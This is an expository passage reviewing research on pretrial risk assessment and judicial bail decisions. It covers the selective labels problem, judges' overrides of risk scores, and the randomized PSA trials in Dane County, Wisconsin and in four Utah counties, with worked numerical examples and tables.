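New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, because each case goes to whichever judge is sitting in that courtroom on that shift. Strict and lenient judges working the same shifts therefore see similar defendants. The lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed, so researchers can see how such people behave after release. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, calls a method that uses this fact "contraction".

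Suppose a lenient judge sees these ten people:

| Person | Predicted risk | Lenient judge's decision | Missed court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Released | No |
| B | 8% | Released | No |
| C | 10% | Jailed | Unknown |
| D | 15% | Released | No |
| E | 20% | Released | Yes |
| F | 25% | Released | No |
| G | 30% | Released | No |
| H | 45% | Jailed | Unknown |
| I | 50% | Released | Yes |
| J | 60% | Released | Yes |

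The lenient judge released eight people, and three of them missed court. A strict judge with ten similar defendants released six, and two of those missed court.

The model can be compared with the strict judge by starting with the eight people the lenient judge released and jailing the riskiest, one at a time, until six are left. J and then I go to jail. Of the six who remain free, only E missed court, so the model has one failure instead of two at the strict judge's jailing rate.

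The same list shows how much jailing the model could avoid. After the model adds only J to those already in jail, three people are in jail and seven are free, two of whom missed court. Under the strict judge, two people also missed court, but four were in jail.

The outcomes are known for everyone the model chooses among, because the lenient judge released them all. But the method can only add to the people the lenient judge jailed, so C stays in jail despite a predicted risk of 10%. If the lenient judge jailed C for a good reason that is missing from the data, such as a remark in court about leaving the country, the model's results benefit from that judgement. Contraction therefore tests the model's ranking combined with the lenient judge's decisions, and it can't show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judges do.

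### The simulated gains

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that their rule could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures.

In the published summary, "crime" refers to these failures and mainly means missing court, the risk New York law directed judges to consider. The researchers also report reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and say the rule could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

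No court has tried this rule. Jailing 41.9% fewer people would mean releasing many whom judges had jailed, so the result partly depends on an estimate of how those people would have behaved. The random assignment of judges makes that estimate much more credible, but both figures are still upper limits.

The simulation also gives the formula the final decision, whereas courts give scores to judges as advice. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions. They conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects in real courts. Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah tested those effects directly.

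### Could other aims explain the judges' choices?

A judge who releases J and jails C may understand their risks but have another reason for the decision. Perhaps J has small children, and the judge thinks jail would do the family too much harm. A formula designed to reduce missed hearings will do so better than this judge, who had a different aim. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and noted that judges might care especially about violent crime or racial inequality.

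Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any aim within a broad class could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions, rather than choosing one aim and checking whether a formula serves it better. The test also allows for the judge having useful information that is missing from the data.

To illustrate the test, suppose a judge applies one level of acceptable risk to everyone under 25 charged with a felony. A researcher divides these defendants into groups by predicted risk. If 45% of the people the judge released from a high-risk group missed court, the judge must be willing to accept a risk of at least 45%.

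In a low-risk group of 100 defendants, one judge released 80, of whom four missed court, and jailed 20. More lenient judges released 95 of a similar 100, and five of those missed court. Even if the five they jailed would all have missed court too, at most ten in each group would miss court if everyone were released. Four of the people the first judge released did so, which leaves at most six of the 20 jailed, or 30%, who would have missed court.

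This judge jailed people with an average risk of 30% or less and released others with an average risk of 45%. No single level of acceptable risk can explain both decisions. Information from the courtroom can't explain them either, because the comparison uses what the released people actually did and the worst that the jailed people could have done.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases. These judges decided 243,118 cases in total, at least 5,000 each. The researchers repeated the test under four assumptions about which facts could change the level of risk a judge would accept.

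| Facts that may change the acceptable risk | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These percentages represent between five and eight of the 25 judges. About half failed before the researchers corrected for the failures likely to occur by chance in so many tests. A judge who passes may still make mistakes, because the test is conservative and can miss them.

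Courthouse News quotes two figures from Rambachan's article for the share of judges who make systematic mistakes, "at least 20%" and "at least 32%." The 20% figure is safer because it holds under all four assumptions, while the 32% figure requires that a judge's aims vary only with race and felony charge. Neither figure measures how much better an algorithm would do, so the outlet was wrong to report that replacing judges with algorithms would be 20% more accurate.

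The test still requires a limit on which facts about a defendant can change the risk a judge will accept. If every fact could, any decision would be consistent with some set of aims. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of marriage, which the data do not record. If married people missed court more often and judges were also more reluctant to jail them, a judge who predicted perfectly could fail the test.

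Protecting the public is a more likely hidden aim, since New York judges seem to worry about danger despite the law. The researchers repeated the test with missed hearings, nonviolent rearrests and violent rearrests as separate outcomes, and at least 20% of the judges still failed. When they combined missed hearings and rearrests, at least 64% failed. Concern about new arrests therefore doesn't explain the results, though a narrower concern, such as fear of gun crime, still might.

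Judges reacted too little to differences in risk, treating very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. Every judge's largest error occurred in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk, and no judge failed the test for the six tenths in between. Most of the largest errors concerned Black defendants, but the calculation gives more weight to errors that can be measured precisely, so the size of each group may affect this result.

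These results favour a limited role for a formula. Replacing the error-prone judges entirely could improve or worsen outcomes, depending on how much harm one assigns to jailing someone who would have returned. Replacing them only where they make systematic mistakes was better than leaving their decisions unchanged. A court could follow this approach by requiring judges to follow the score when it is very high or very low and letting them decide the other cases.

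Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and critic of such systems, told Courthouse News that deciding when to jail people is a philosophical and political question. "An algorithm is the opposite of a conversation," she said. Her objection is stronger against a rule that replaces the judge than against Rambachan's test, which is meant to avoid choosing an aim for the judge. Whoever designs a replacement rule must choose a number for the harm of an unnecessary night in jail, because the data do not include one.

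### Measuring overrides where judges saw the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a modern risk score. They describe the unnamed city as large, in the mid-Atlantic region, and one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial instrument. Their data run from October 2016 to March 2020.

Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity. The report also listed the facts behind the scores and gave a release recommendation. The recommendation was release without conditions in about 25% of cases, release with telephone check-ins in 11%, release with in-person check-ins in 48%, and detention in the remaining 16% or so. The judge also saw information that did not go into the scores, such as details of the charges, the person's address, and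 notes from pretrial staff about anything that made the case more serious.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. That works out to roughly ten decisions stricter than recommended and nine more lenient in every 100 cases.

Some of these overrides reflect leniency or strictness, and others reflect a different view of who is risky. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared the people each judge released with those the score would have released at the same rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people, and 20% of those 70 miss court or are arrested again. The researchers compare them with the 70 people who have the lowest risk scores. If only 17% of that group would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's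 choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by three percentage points.

The measure shows only whether a judge's departures from the score's ranking made failures more or less common. It does not penalise strictness, because a judge who released fewer people, but in the order of their scores, would show no difference.

The 70 lowest scorers will include some whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They compared judges, who were again assigned to cases almost at random. For instance, among people below a certain score, the failure rate might be 10% for judges who release 80% of them and 11% for judges who release 90%. Extending this trend gives an estimate of 12% for a judge who released everyone. The researchers repeated this at many scores to match each judge's release rate.

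The result depends heavily on that line. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed person, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But they got similar results from several ways of drawing the line, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and put limits on the rest.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

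About 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random choices.

This is stronger evidence than the New York studies provide about how well judges use a score. It is also harder to dismiss by saying that judges had other aims, because the city's law allows them to consider only whether a person will miss court or be arrested again. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes, only violent crimes, or a measure that weighted each kind of failure by its social cost. Judges might still have had aims the law forbids, but their decisions would then have served the law's aims less well than following the score.

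The result also does not depend on an unusually sophisticated algorithm. The city's point scale predicted failures almost as well as a gradient-boosted model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find mixed evidence that machine learning outperforms older methods in this field. They suggest that its advantages are small when a forecast relies on a few facts such as age and criminal record.

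The successful judges were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and they overrode the score about as often and for similar defendants. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the score did not include.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the score. The successful judges did better than the models of them, which suggests that they learned something useful from the rest of the report or the hearing. The less successful judges did worse than their models because the extra information made their decisions worse.

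The researchers found that less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warnings that pretrial staff had added to the report. These judges were also more likely to set money bail, which makes release depend on what people can pay as well as on their risk. The successful judges more often ordered counselling or drug treatment.

Less successful judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. NBER's chart shows their release rate falling by as much as 12 percentage points within a few work periods, with no such drop among the successful judges. The additional people detained mostly had low scores, and the researchers detected no improvement in the failure rate.

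In a survey, the less successful judges gave far more importance to demographic factors, including race, when deciding whether to set money bail. The more successful judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. Survey answers are weaker evidence than court decisions, but here the answers are consistent with the decisions.

Requiring every judge to follow the score would prevent many bad overrides, but also the good ones. To let only the best judges override it, a court would have to identify them from their results, because their recorded characteristics are much like those of other judges. That would require many cases and the same estimates about jailed people. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most useful facts missing from the score, such as what a defendant can afford to pay, but they did not test this.

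### What closer adherence might do

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compared judges who usually followed recommendations to release with judges who often did not. Fifteen percent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

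The judges who followed the advice most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet defendants assigned to the two groups committed new offenses at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the advice more often, more people could go home without affecting public safety.

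When these judges departed from the advice, they often did so because they gave more weight than the instrument did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Goh and colleagues found much the same in New York City. A judge's age, earlier occupation and area helped predict how often the judge followed the advice, but about half of the variation between judges remained unexplained.

The RAND results compare different judges, so they do not show what happens when a court tells a reluctant judge to comply. Kentucky tried to change judges' behaviour by law, and missed hearings and new crimes both rose. The RAND finding about safety also concerns new offending, so it does not establish that more releases would leave court attendance unchanged.

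### Judges as simple rules

Defenders of judicial discretion often argue that judges consider the whole person, while a risk assessment instrument uses only a few recorded facts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tested how well recorded facts alone could reproduce judges' decisions. They studied 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a bail hearing, the magistrate could grant a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or require the person to pay for release.

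For each magistrate, the researchers found all the small decision trees that reproduced the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. If none of these trees matched the magistrate's decision in a case, the researchers called the case unexplainable. Depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of cases were unexplainable. The researchers read the records for a sample of these cases and traced each one to one of three causes: an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that came up at the hearing but was not in the database.

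With these cases excluded, decision trees no more than five questions deep matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The questions covered facts such as the person's age, pending cases and earlier revocations of release.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. A rule that always refused a personal bond would have matched 82.5% of the decisions, because the magistrates refused one in that share of all the cases. Removing the cases that no tree could explain also raises the scores of the remaining trees. The study reasonably supports the idea that magistrates rely heavily on a few recorded facts, but it doesn't show that the hearing rarely matters. The third cause of unexplainable cases is the kind of information that judges say they need discretion to use.

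A model trained on one Houston magistrate's decisions did much worse at predicting another's. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. For someone arrested in Houston, the choice of magistrate could therefore matter as much as anything in the file. The researchers did not measure what defendants did after release, so they can't tell which magistrate's approach was better.

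### What the people in jail would have done

Disagreement between judges is useful to researchers because some judges release people whom others would jail. But it can also undermine a common assumption in this kind of research, that every defendant released by a strict judge would also be released by any more lenient judge. This implies that judges agree on who is riskier and differ only in how much risk they accept. Two judges who treat young defendants in opposite ways don't fit that assumption.

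Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, dropped this assumption and asked how much they could still learn from the New York data. The first of the two policies they considered would release everyone. The random assignment of judges was enough to put useful limits on the results of this policy, and the newly released people would probably fail more often than those whom judges already release. This suggests that New York's judges have some ability to identify riskier defendants, even if a formula could do better.

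The second policy would require the strictest 90% of judges to release as many people as the most lenient 10% do. Random assignment alone could not show how the additional people would behave, even though this seems like a smaller change, because strict judges might meet the quota by releasing people whom no judge had ever released. To get a useful answer, Kolesár and colleagues had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree. They based that limit on panels of judges in São Paulo, Brazil, who had ruled on the same cases, so the conclusion about New York depends partly on how often those judges disagreed.

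Missing outcomes also affect how a model learns in the first place. Steging and Zbiegień show this with their 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. They treated the outcome as unknown when a court had denied bail and also when the person had not paid the full amount, since most of those people stayed in jail too. Their five methods treat a jailed man's missing outcome in very different ways:

| What the method does with a jailed person | What it assumes |
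|---|---|
| Uses the court record, which usually shows no missed date | He would have come to court if released |
| Counts him as a failure | The judge was right that he would not come |
| Leaves him out | Jailed people are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leaves him out, but gives more weight to released people whose cases usually end in jail | The data include everything that influenced the bail decision |
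| Copies the outcome of the released people most like him | The recorded facts are enough to find people who are truly alike |

Steging and Zbiegień used each method to train three kinds of model, from a standard logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees. The choice of method changed which facts the models relied on. It also changed their predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. An analyst's decision about how to record people in jail could therefore affect a defendant's score more than a county's choice of software.

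Testing the models on people with known outcomes did little to show which method was right. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, every combination of method and model scored between about 10 and 11.5. All of them predicted poorly, and their accuracy differed too little to settle a disagreement about someone in jail.

This is a less serious problem for Kleinberg and colleagues' contraction test, which evaluates a model using what released people actually did. A model that had learned a poor ranking from bad data would therefore show a smaller gain. The problem is more serious when a simulation releases people whom even lenient judges would rarely release.

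A court could check such a simulation only by releasing some of those people. Kentucky's automatic release programme did something like this for low-level charges, but it could not show how the people judges are most determined to jail would have behaved if released.

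## Randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin and Utah

Comparisons of judges with formulas depended on assumptions about people in jail, and the reforms in New Jersey and Kentucky changed several things at once. A randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can show more directly what judges do differently when they see it. If cases receive a PSA report at random, those with and without one should be alike on average in every other way, including in unrecorded ways. A difference in judges' decisions too large to be chance must then come from the report.

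A Harvard-led research team ran randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, as part of a series with similar designs. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder, paid for some of this research.

Both trials randomized whether the judge saw the PSA report, but a judge still decided on release in every case. The report contained the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation from the local decision framework. Vera did much the same in 1961, when it sent the court only half of its recommendations. The trials therefore directly measure how the report changed decisions, and how often defendants later missed court or were arrested. They do not directly measure the effect of bail on defendants, because judges still chose who had to pay it. They also cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendation or the criminal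 history printed beside them.

### Odd and even case numbers in Dane County

A clerk in Dane County numbered cases in the order they entered the system. Court staff calculated the PSA for everyone, but gave the judge the report only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not time a charge to get or avoid a report.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first arrests of 1,891 people in its first 12 months, with a year of follow-up for each. They described these data as preliminary.

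The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no commercial bondsmen, so a defendant must deposit the full amount. The judge's choice did not fully determine who was released. Some people with a signature bond stayed in jail because another authority, such as immigration, had asked the jail to hold them, and some people with cash bail paid it and left. About a third of those with bail of $1,000 or less later missed a court date, so at least that many had been released.

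| | No PSA report (943 cases) | PSA report (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New arrest for violence | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are nearly the same, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the report had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But each half had fewer than 1,000 cases, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The true change in signature bonds could be up to about four percentage points in either direction.

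A judge who saw the report in half the cases might have applied what they learned from it to the other half, which would hide part of the report's effect. Imai and colleagues tested for this by checking whether decisions depended on how many reports the judge had seen on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of it, but their simulations suggest the test would reliably detect only a large influence, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test was also not designed to detect slow learning over several months.

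### Differences by sex and race

A small average effect can conceal larger effects on particular groups. These are the shares of each group that received a signature bond:

| | No PSA report | PSA report |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| White men | 75.9% | 73.4% |

When given the report, the judge was slightly more lenient towards women and slightly stricter towards men. But the data included only 400 women, and chance could easily produce a gap of almost eight points between two groups of 200. Chance could easily explain the difference for men too. The gap between white and non-white men hardly changed, and there were too few women to compare by race.

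Imai and colleagues then estimated how the report affected people with different levels of risk. By their estimate, 67% of defendants would come to court whatever the judge decided, and 20% would miss a date even with high bail. Another 6% would come if the judge set a small bail, and 7% would come only with bail above $1,000. A useful report should make the judge more lenient with people who would come anyway and stricter with those who would come only if bail were set.

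The report seemed to make the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk, so it did not help the judge tell safe women from risky ones. It may have made the judge stricter with men at risk of a violent arrest without changing decisions about safe men, which is closer to what its designers wanted. These changes widened the gap between how the judge treated men and women of similar risk, and the widening was statistically significant for people at risk of a violent arrest. There was no significant change in how the judge treated white and non-white men of similar risk.

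These estimates are weaker evidence than the simple comparison of the two halves. Nobody can observe which kind of defendant a person is, so the researchers had to infer it from age, criminal record and other recorded facts. They also had to assume that these facts covered everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour, but lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, which were not in the data. The main patterns remained in checks that allowed for some missing information, but the estimates for women became very uncertain. Comparing several groups on three outcomes and four levels of risk will also usually produce a few differences by chance.

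### Changes that cancelled out

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of the trial, suggests an explanation for the equal bail rates in the two halves other than the judge ignoring the report. Because staff had calculated the PSA for every case, the researchers could also check how often the judge agreed with the recommendation without having seen it.

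| PSA recommendation | Judge set cash bail without the report | Judge set cash bail with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

When given the report, the judge set cash bail less often if the PSA recommended a signature bond and more often if it recommended cash. These changes largely offset each other, so the total number of cash bail decisions stayed almost the same. Overall agreement between the judge's decisions and the PSA's recommendations rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) that is unlikely to be due to chance.

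The judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations in cases where the report was provided. Most of these overrides were lenient. The judge gave a signature bond in 162 cases where the framework recommended cash bail, and set cash bail in 70 where it recommended a signature bond.

### Counting unnecessary bail

Following a recommendation more often helps only if the recommendation is right. Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if it matches what the person would do on a signature bond. A judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then fails, or setting cash bail for someone who would not have failed on a signature bond. Court records show every error of the first kind, but because of selective labels, they don't show which bail orders were unnecessary.

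Randomization does not reveal how many unnecessary bail orders the judge made, but it does show whether the number went up or down. The first release of the trial data gives these figures for new arrests:

| | No PSA report | PSA report |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

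Because the cases were divided at random, about the same share of people in each half would have avoided arrest on a signature bond. If that share is 70%, and 52.4% of people without the report received a signature bond and avoided arrest, the other 17.6% must have received cash bail unnecessarily. With the report, the figures are 53.1% and 16.9%. A true share of 65% or 75% would change both estimates of unnecessary bail, but the difference would still be 0.7 points. Errors of leniency also fell, by 1.1 points, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points.

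That small improvement could easily be due to chance. In a raw comparison of this size, the margin of error is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records, which should narrow the margin, and used updated outcomes. They found no statistically significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. The update changed one outcome considerably, lowering the share of people who missed court from 29% in the first paper to 18% in the reanalysis.

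In a commentary on the published study, D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, shows in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that courts need only two familiar figures to make this calculation. They are the change in the release rate and the change in the share of all defendants who were released and then failed. If an unnecessary bail costs ℓ times as much as an error of leniency, the change in total cost is:

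(1 + ℓ) × (change in released-and-failed share) − ℓ × (change in release rate)

In the table, the released-and-failed share fell by 1.1 points and the signature-bond rate by 0.4. If both kinds of error count equally, ℓ is 1 and the formula gives −2.1 + 0.4, the same 1.7-point fall. A county that considers unnecessary bail the worse error can use a higher ℓ.

### The PSA without a judge

The PSA did not set bail on its own for any defendant in Dane County, so the trial has no group that shows what would happen if it did. Researchers can still calculate what the PSA would have recommended in every past case, which they cannot do for a human judge. They can compare those recommendations with the judges' decisions in the cases where the two differed.

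D'Amour met the same difficulty while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records for everyone its officers had approved, so the company could easily check a program that was stricter than the officers. When the program approved someone the officers had refused, the company had no repayment record to check that decision against.

In the half of the Dane County trial without reports, following the PSA alone would have added bail in 195 cases where the judge did not set it and removed bail in 89 where the judge did. Suppose that 78 of the 195 people, or 40%, were arrested again and the other 117 did not need bail. Even if none of the 89 needed bail either, following the PSA would have produced at least 28 more unnecessary bail orders than the judge did.

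The change in the total number of errors is less certain. If the PSA alone determined each decision, it would correct 78 errors and add 117 in the cases where it was stricter, a net increase of 39. In the 89 other cases, its recommendations could be anywhere from all right to all wrong, so the overall change could range from 50 fewer errors to 128 more.

Violent arrests are much rarer, so the comparison is clearer. If 16 of the 195 people were arrested for violence, the PSA would correct 16 of the judge's errors and add 179 new ones. Overall, it would make between 74 and 252 more errors than the judge, depending on the outcomes for the other 89 people.

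Ben-Michael and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The PSA alone would have set unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge for all three outcomes. It would also have made significantly more total errors for violent arrests. The increase in unnecessary bail was especially large for non-white defendants. For white defendants and for women, the increase was not statistically significant for missed court dates or new arrests. Errors of leniency generally did not differ significantly. The researchers narrowed the possible ranges by using both halves of the trial, since each half has data on how some people behaved on a signature bond.

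The preference between the judge and the PSA alone also depends on how bad each error is considered to be. For violent arrests, the judge did better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that led to such an arrest. For missed court dates, an unnecessary bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that led to one. Below those values, it was unclear from the data which was better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

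### A strict framework or a poor forecast

The PSA alone did worse mainly because Dane County's framework was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases while the judge set it in about 25%. Most defendants would not have been arrested again, so a stricter rule usually leads to more unnecessary bail. When very few people are arrested for violence, a rule that gives everyone a signature bond makes few errors by this count without predicting anything.

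The result is therefore stronger evidence against the county's cut-offs than against the PSA's ranking of defendants. The Dane County comparison lets release rates differ, so a judge could rank people less accurately than the PSA and still make fewer errors than a framework that sets bail too often. In the mid-Atlantic city where most judges' overrides made outcomes worse, researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate.

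In the first paper on the trial, Imai and colleagues also found that the framework was too harsh. They estimated that a signature bond was the best choice for the vast majority of defendants, unless a missed court date or new arrest is considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. This was true even of most defendants for whom the framework recommended cash bail, so they called the recommendation only mildly informative.

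Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases where the judge would benefit from seeing or following the PSA. For new arrests, the best rule was to provide the report only for people with relatively high scores on both scales and a violence flag. This rule would cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never providing the report. A similar rule for when to follow the recommendation improved the worst-case result by only 0.4 points.

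They also gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, it set unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. They told the model to set bail if the risks were "too high" but did not define "too high", so the test measured how strict the model was as well as how well it forecast. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger.

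### Paper files in four Utah counties

The Utah trial took place in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties, where a judge first considers bail without a hearing, so no prosecutor, defence lawyer or defendant speaks. The judge reads the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two, and may look up the defendant's criminal history online. The judge also decides in this review whether the police had enough evidence for the arrest.

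The trial randomly assigned defendants, rather than cases, to a group with or without a PSA report, so a defendant who was arrested again stayed in the same group. The trial excluded people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read. In their 2026 paper on triage scores, Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases, using only each person's first arrest in the study period.

In Utah, the report led judges to grant release on recognizance (ROR) more often. They granted it to 924 people (about 18%) without the report and 1,137 people (about 24%) with it. This five-point increase has a margin of error of less than two points. Nearly everyone else got cash bail, since judges rarely ordered defendants held without bail.

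Judges were still far stricter than the PSA. The paper reports that judges imposed cash bail despite a PSA recommendation of ROR in 52.7% of all cases without the report and 46.1% of all cases with it. Of the people the PSA recommended for ROR, judges denied it to about 80% without the report and 72% with it.

| | No PSA report | PSA report |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended ROR | 66% | 64% |
| Judge granted ROR when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
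| Judge granted ROR when the PSA did not | 15% | 16% |

Almost all of the increase came from people whom the PSA recommended for ROR, as one would expect if judges were responding to the recommendation.

The two trials' seemingly contradictory results are consistent because the judges started from different release rates. Both frameworks recommended release without cash bail in roughly 65% of cases. The Dane County judge was already releasing about 75% of people without cash bail, while the Utah judges were releasing 18%. In both places the report moved judges towards the recommendation. In Wisconsin this meant more bail for some people and less for others, and in Utah it mostly meant less bail. The report may also have had more influence in Utah because judges had little other information, though the trials did not test that explanation.

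### Rearrest in Utah

Imai and colleagues report how many people in each group had a new arrest or citation for an offence punishable by jail within two years:

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | No PSA report | PSA report |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended ROR, judge granted it | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| PSA recommended ROR, judge set cash bail | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| PSA did not recommend ROR, judge granted it | 17.4% | 15.9% |
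| PSA did not recommend ROR, judge set cash bail | 23.1% | 23.9% |

People with cash bail were arrested more often than people with ROR, but this does not show that bail caused crime, because judges probably set bail for people who already seemed riskier. The figures also do not show that judges chose well, since nobody knows how the people with bail would have behaved without it. Some of them also spent time in jail, where they could not be arrested for a new offence in the community.

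The two groups as a whole can be compared more safely because they were formed at random. Weighting the four rates by the number of people in each row gives an overall rearrest rate of about 16% without the report and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the report, judges granted more ROR without a clear rise in rearrests, though a rise of about two percentage points is still possible.

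### From risk scores to triage scores

Because a risk score leaves out what bail would change, the 2026 paper proposes a "triage score," which would also estimate what would happen with cash bail. It divides defendants into four types:

- **Safe:** no new arrest with either decision.
- **Preventable:** a new arrest after ROR but not with cash bail.
- **Backlash:** a new arrest with cash bail but not after ROR, perhaps because the person lost a job in jail or went into debt to pay.
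- **Rearrested either way:** a new arrest with either decision. The paper calls this type "hopeless."

The first Dane County analysis assumed that harsher bail never makes anyone more likely to fail, which excluded the backlash type. The Houston finding that detention increased later charges is some reason to include that type.

The best decision for each type depends on the utilities assigned to new arrests and cash bail. Suppose a new arrest has a utility of −1, whichever decision came before it, and cash bail has a utility of −0.2 because it burdens the defendant and the jail.

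| Type | Cost of ROR | Cost of cash bail | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.2 | ROR |
| Preventable | 1 | 0.2 | Cash bail |
| Backlash | 0 | 1.2 | ROR |
| Rearrested either way | 1 | 1.2 | ROR |

In two hypothetical groups of 100 defendants, 40 people per group would be arrested again after release on recognizance (ROR), so both groups would get the same risk score.

| | Group A | Group B |
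|---|---|---|
| Safe | 55 | 40 |
| Preventable | 30 | 5 |
| Backlash | 5 | 20 |
| Rearrested either way | 10 | 35 |
| Total cost of ROR for everyone | 40 | 40 |
| Total cost of cash bail for everyone | 35 | 75 |

Cash bail is slightly better than ROR for group A and much worse for group B. A decision based on risk alone would not account for this difference. In the paper's framework, it would assign no loss to an arrest after cash bail, so bail would appear to have a loss of only 20 in both groups and to be the better choice for both.

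Calculating these totals doesn't require knowing each person's type. In group A, bail costs 20 for its burden plus 15 for the 15 people arrested despite it. If the group instead had 60 safe people, 25 preventable and 15 rearrested either way, 40 would still be arrested after ROR and 15 with bail, so the totals would be the same. Imai and colleagues restrict the costs to forms with this property, because no data could reveal how many people of each type there are.

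### What judges knew

To estimate how people given cash bail would have behaved on ROR, the researchers need to compare them with similar people who got ROR. This works only if the data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. That assumption is more believable in Utah than in Dane County because Utah judges held no hearing where they could learn information missing from the file. The researchers obtained the materials the judges had seen, including the police accounts.

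Those accounts were too varied to enter as simple facts, so the researchers used a language model to turn each one into numbers and trained another program to keep the parts relevant to bail and rearrest. The comparison could still be wrong if this process lost an important detail, such as a threat to a witness. A judge might also remember a defendant from an earlier case, which no document would record.

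Randomization alone is enough to compare judges with and without the report when the choice is only between ROR and cash bail. This assumption matters when the researchers ask what a new decision rule would do.

### Whether the report helped in Utah

With the costs in the table above, the total cost of a set of decisions is 0.2 times the share of people given bail, plus the share arrested again. The report reduced the share given bail by about 5.3 percentage points, and the rearrest rate was about 0.8 points higher. The reduction in bail lowers the total cost by about 1.1 points, slightly more than the increase in rearrests raises it. The two effects would cancel out if bail cost about 0.16 as much as a rearrest. But if the true increase in rearrests was at the top of its margin of error, bail would have to cost about 0.4 as much for them to cancel out.

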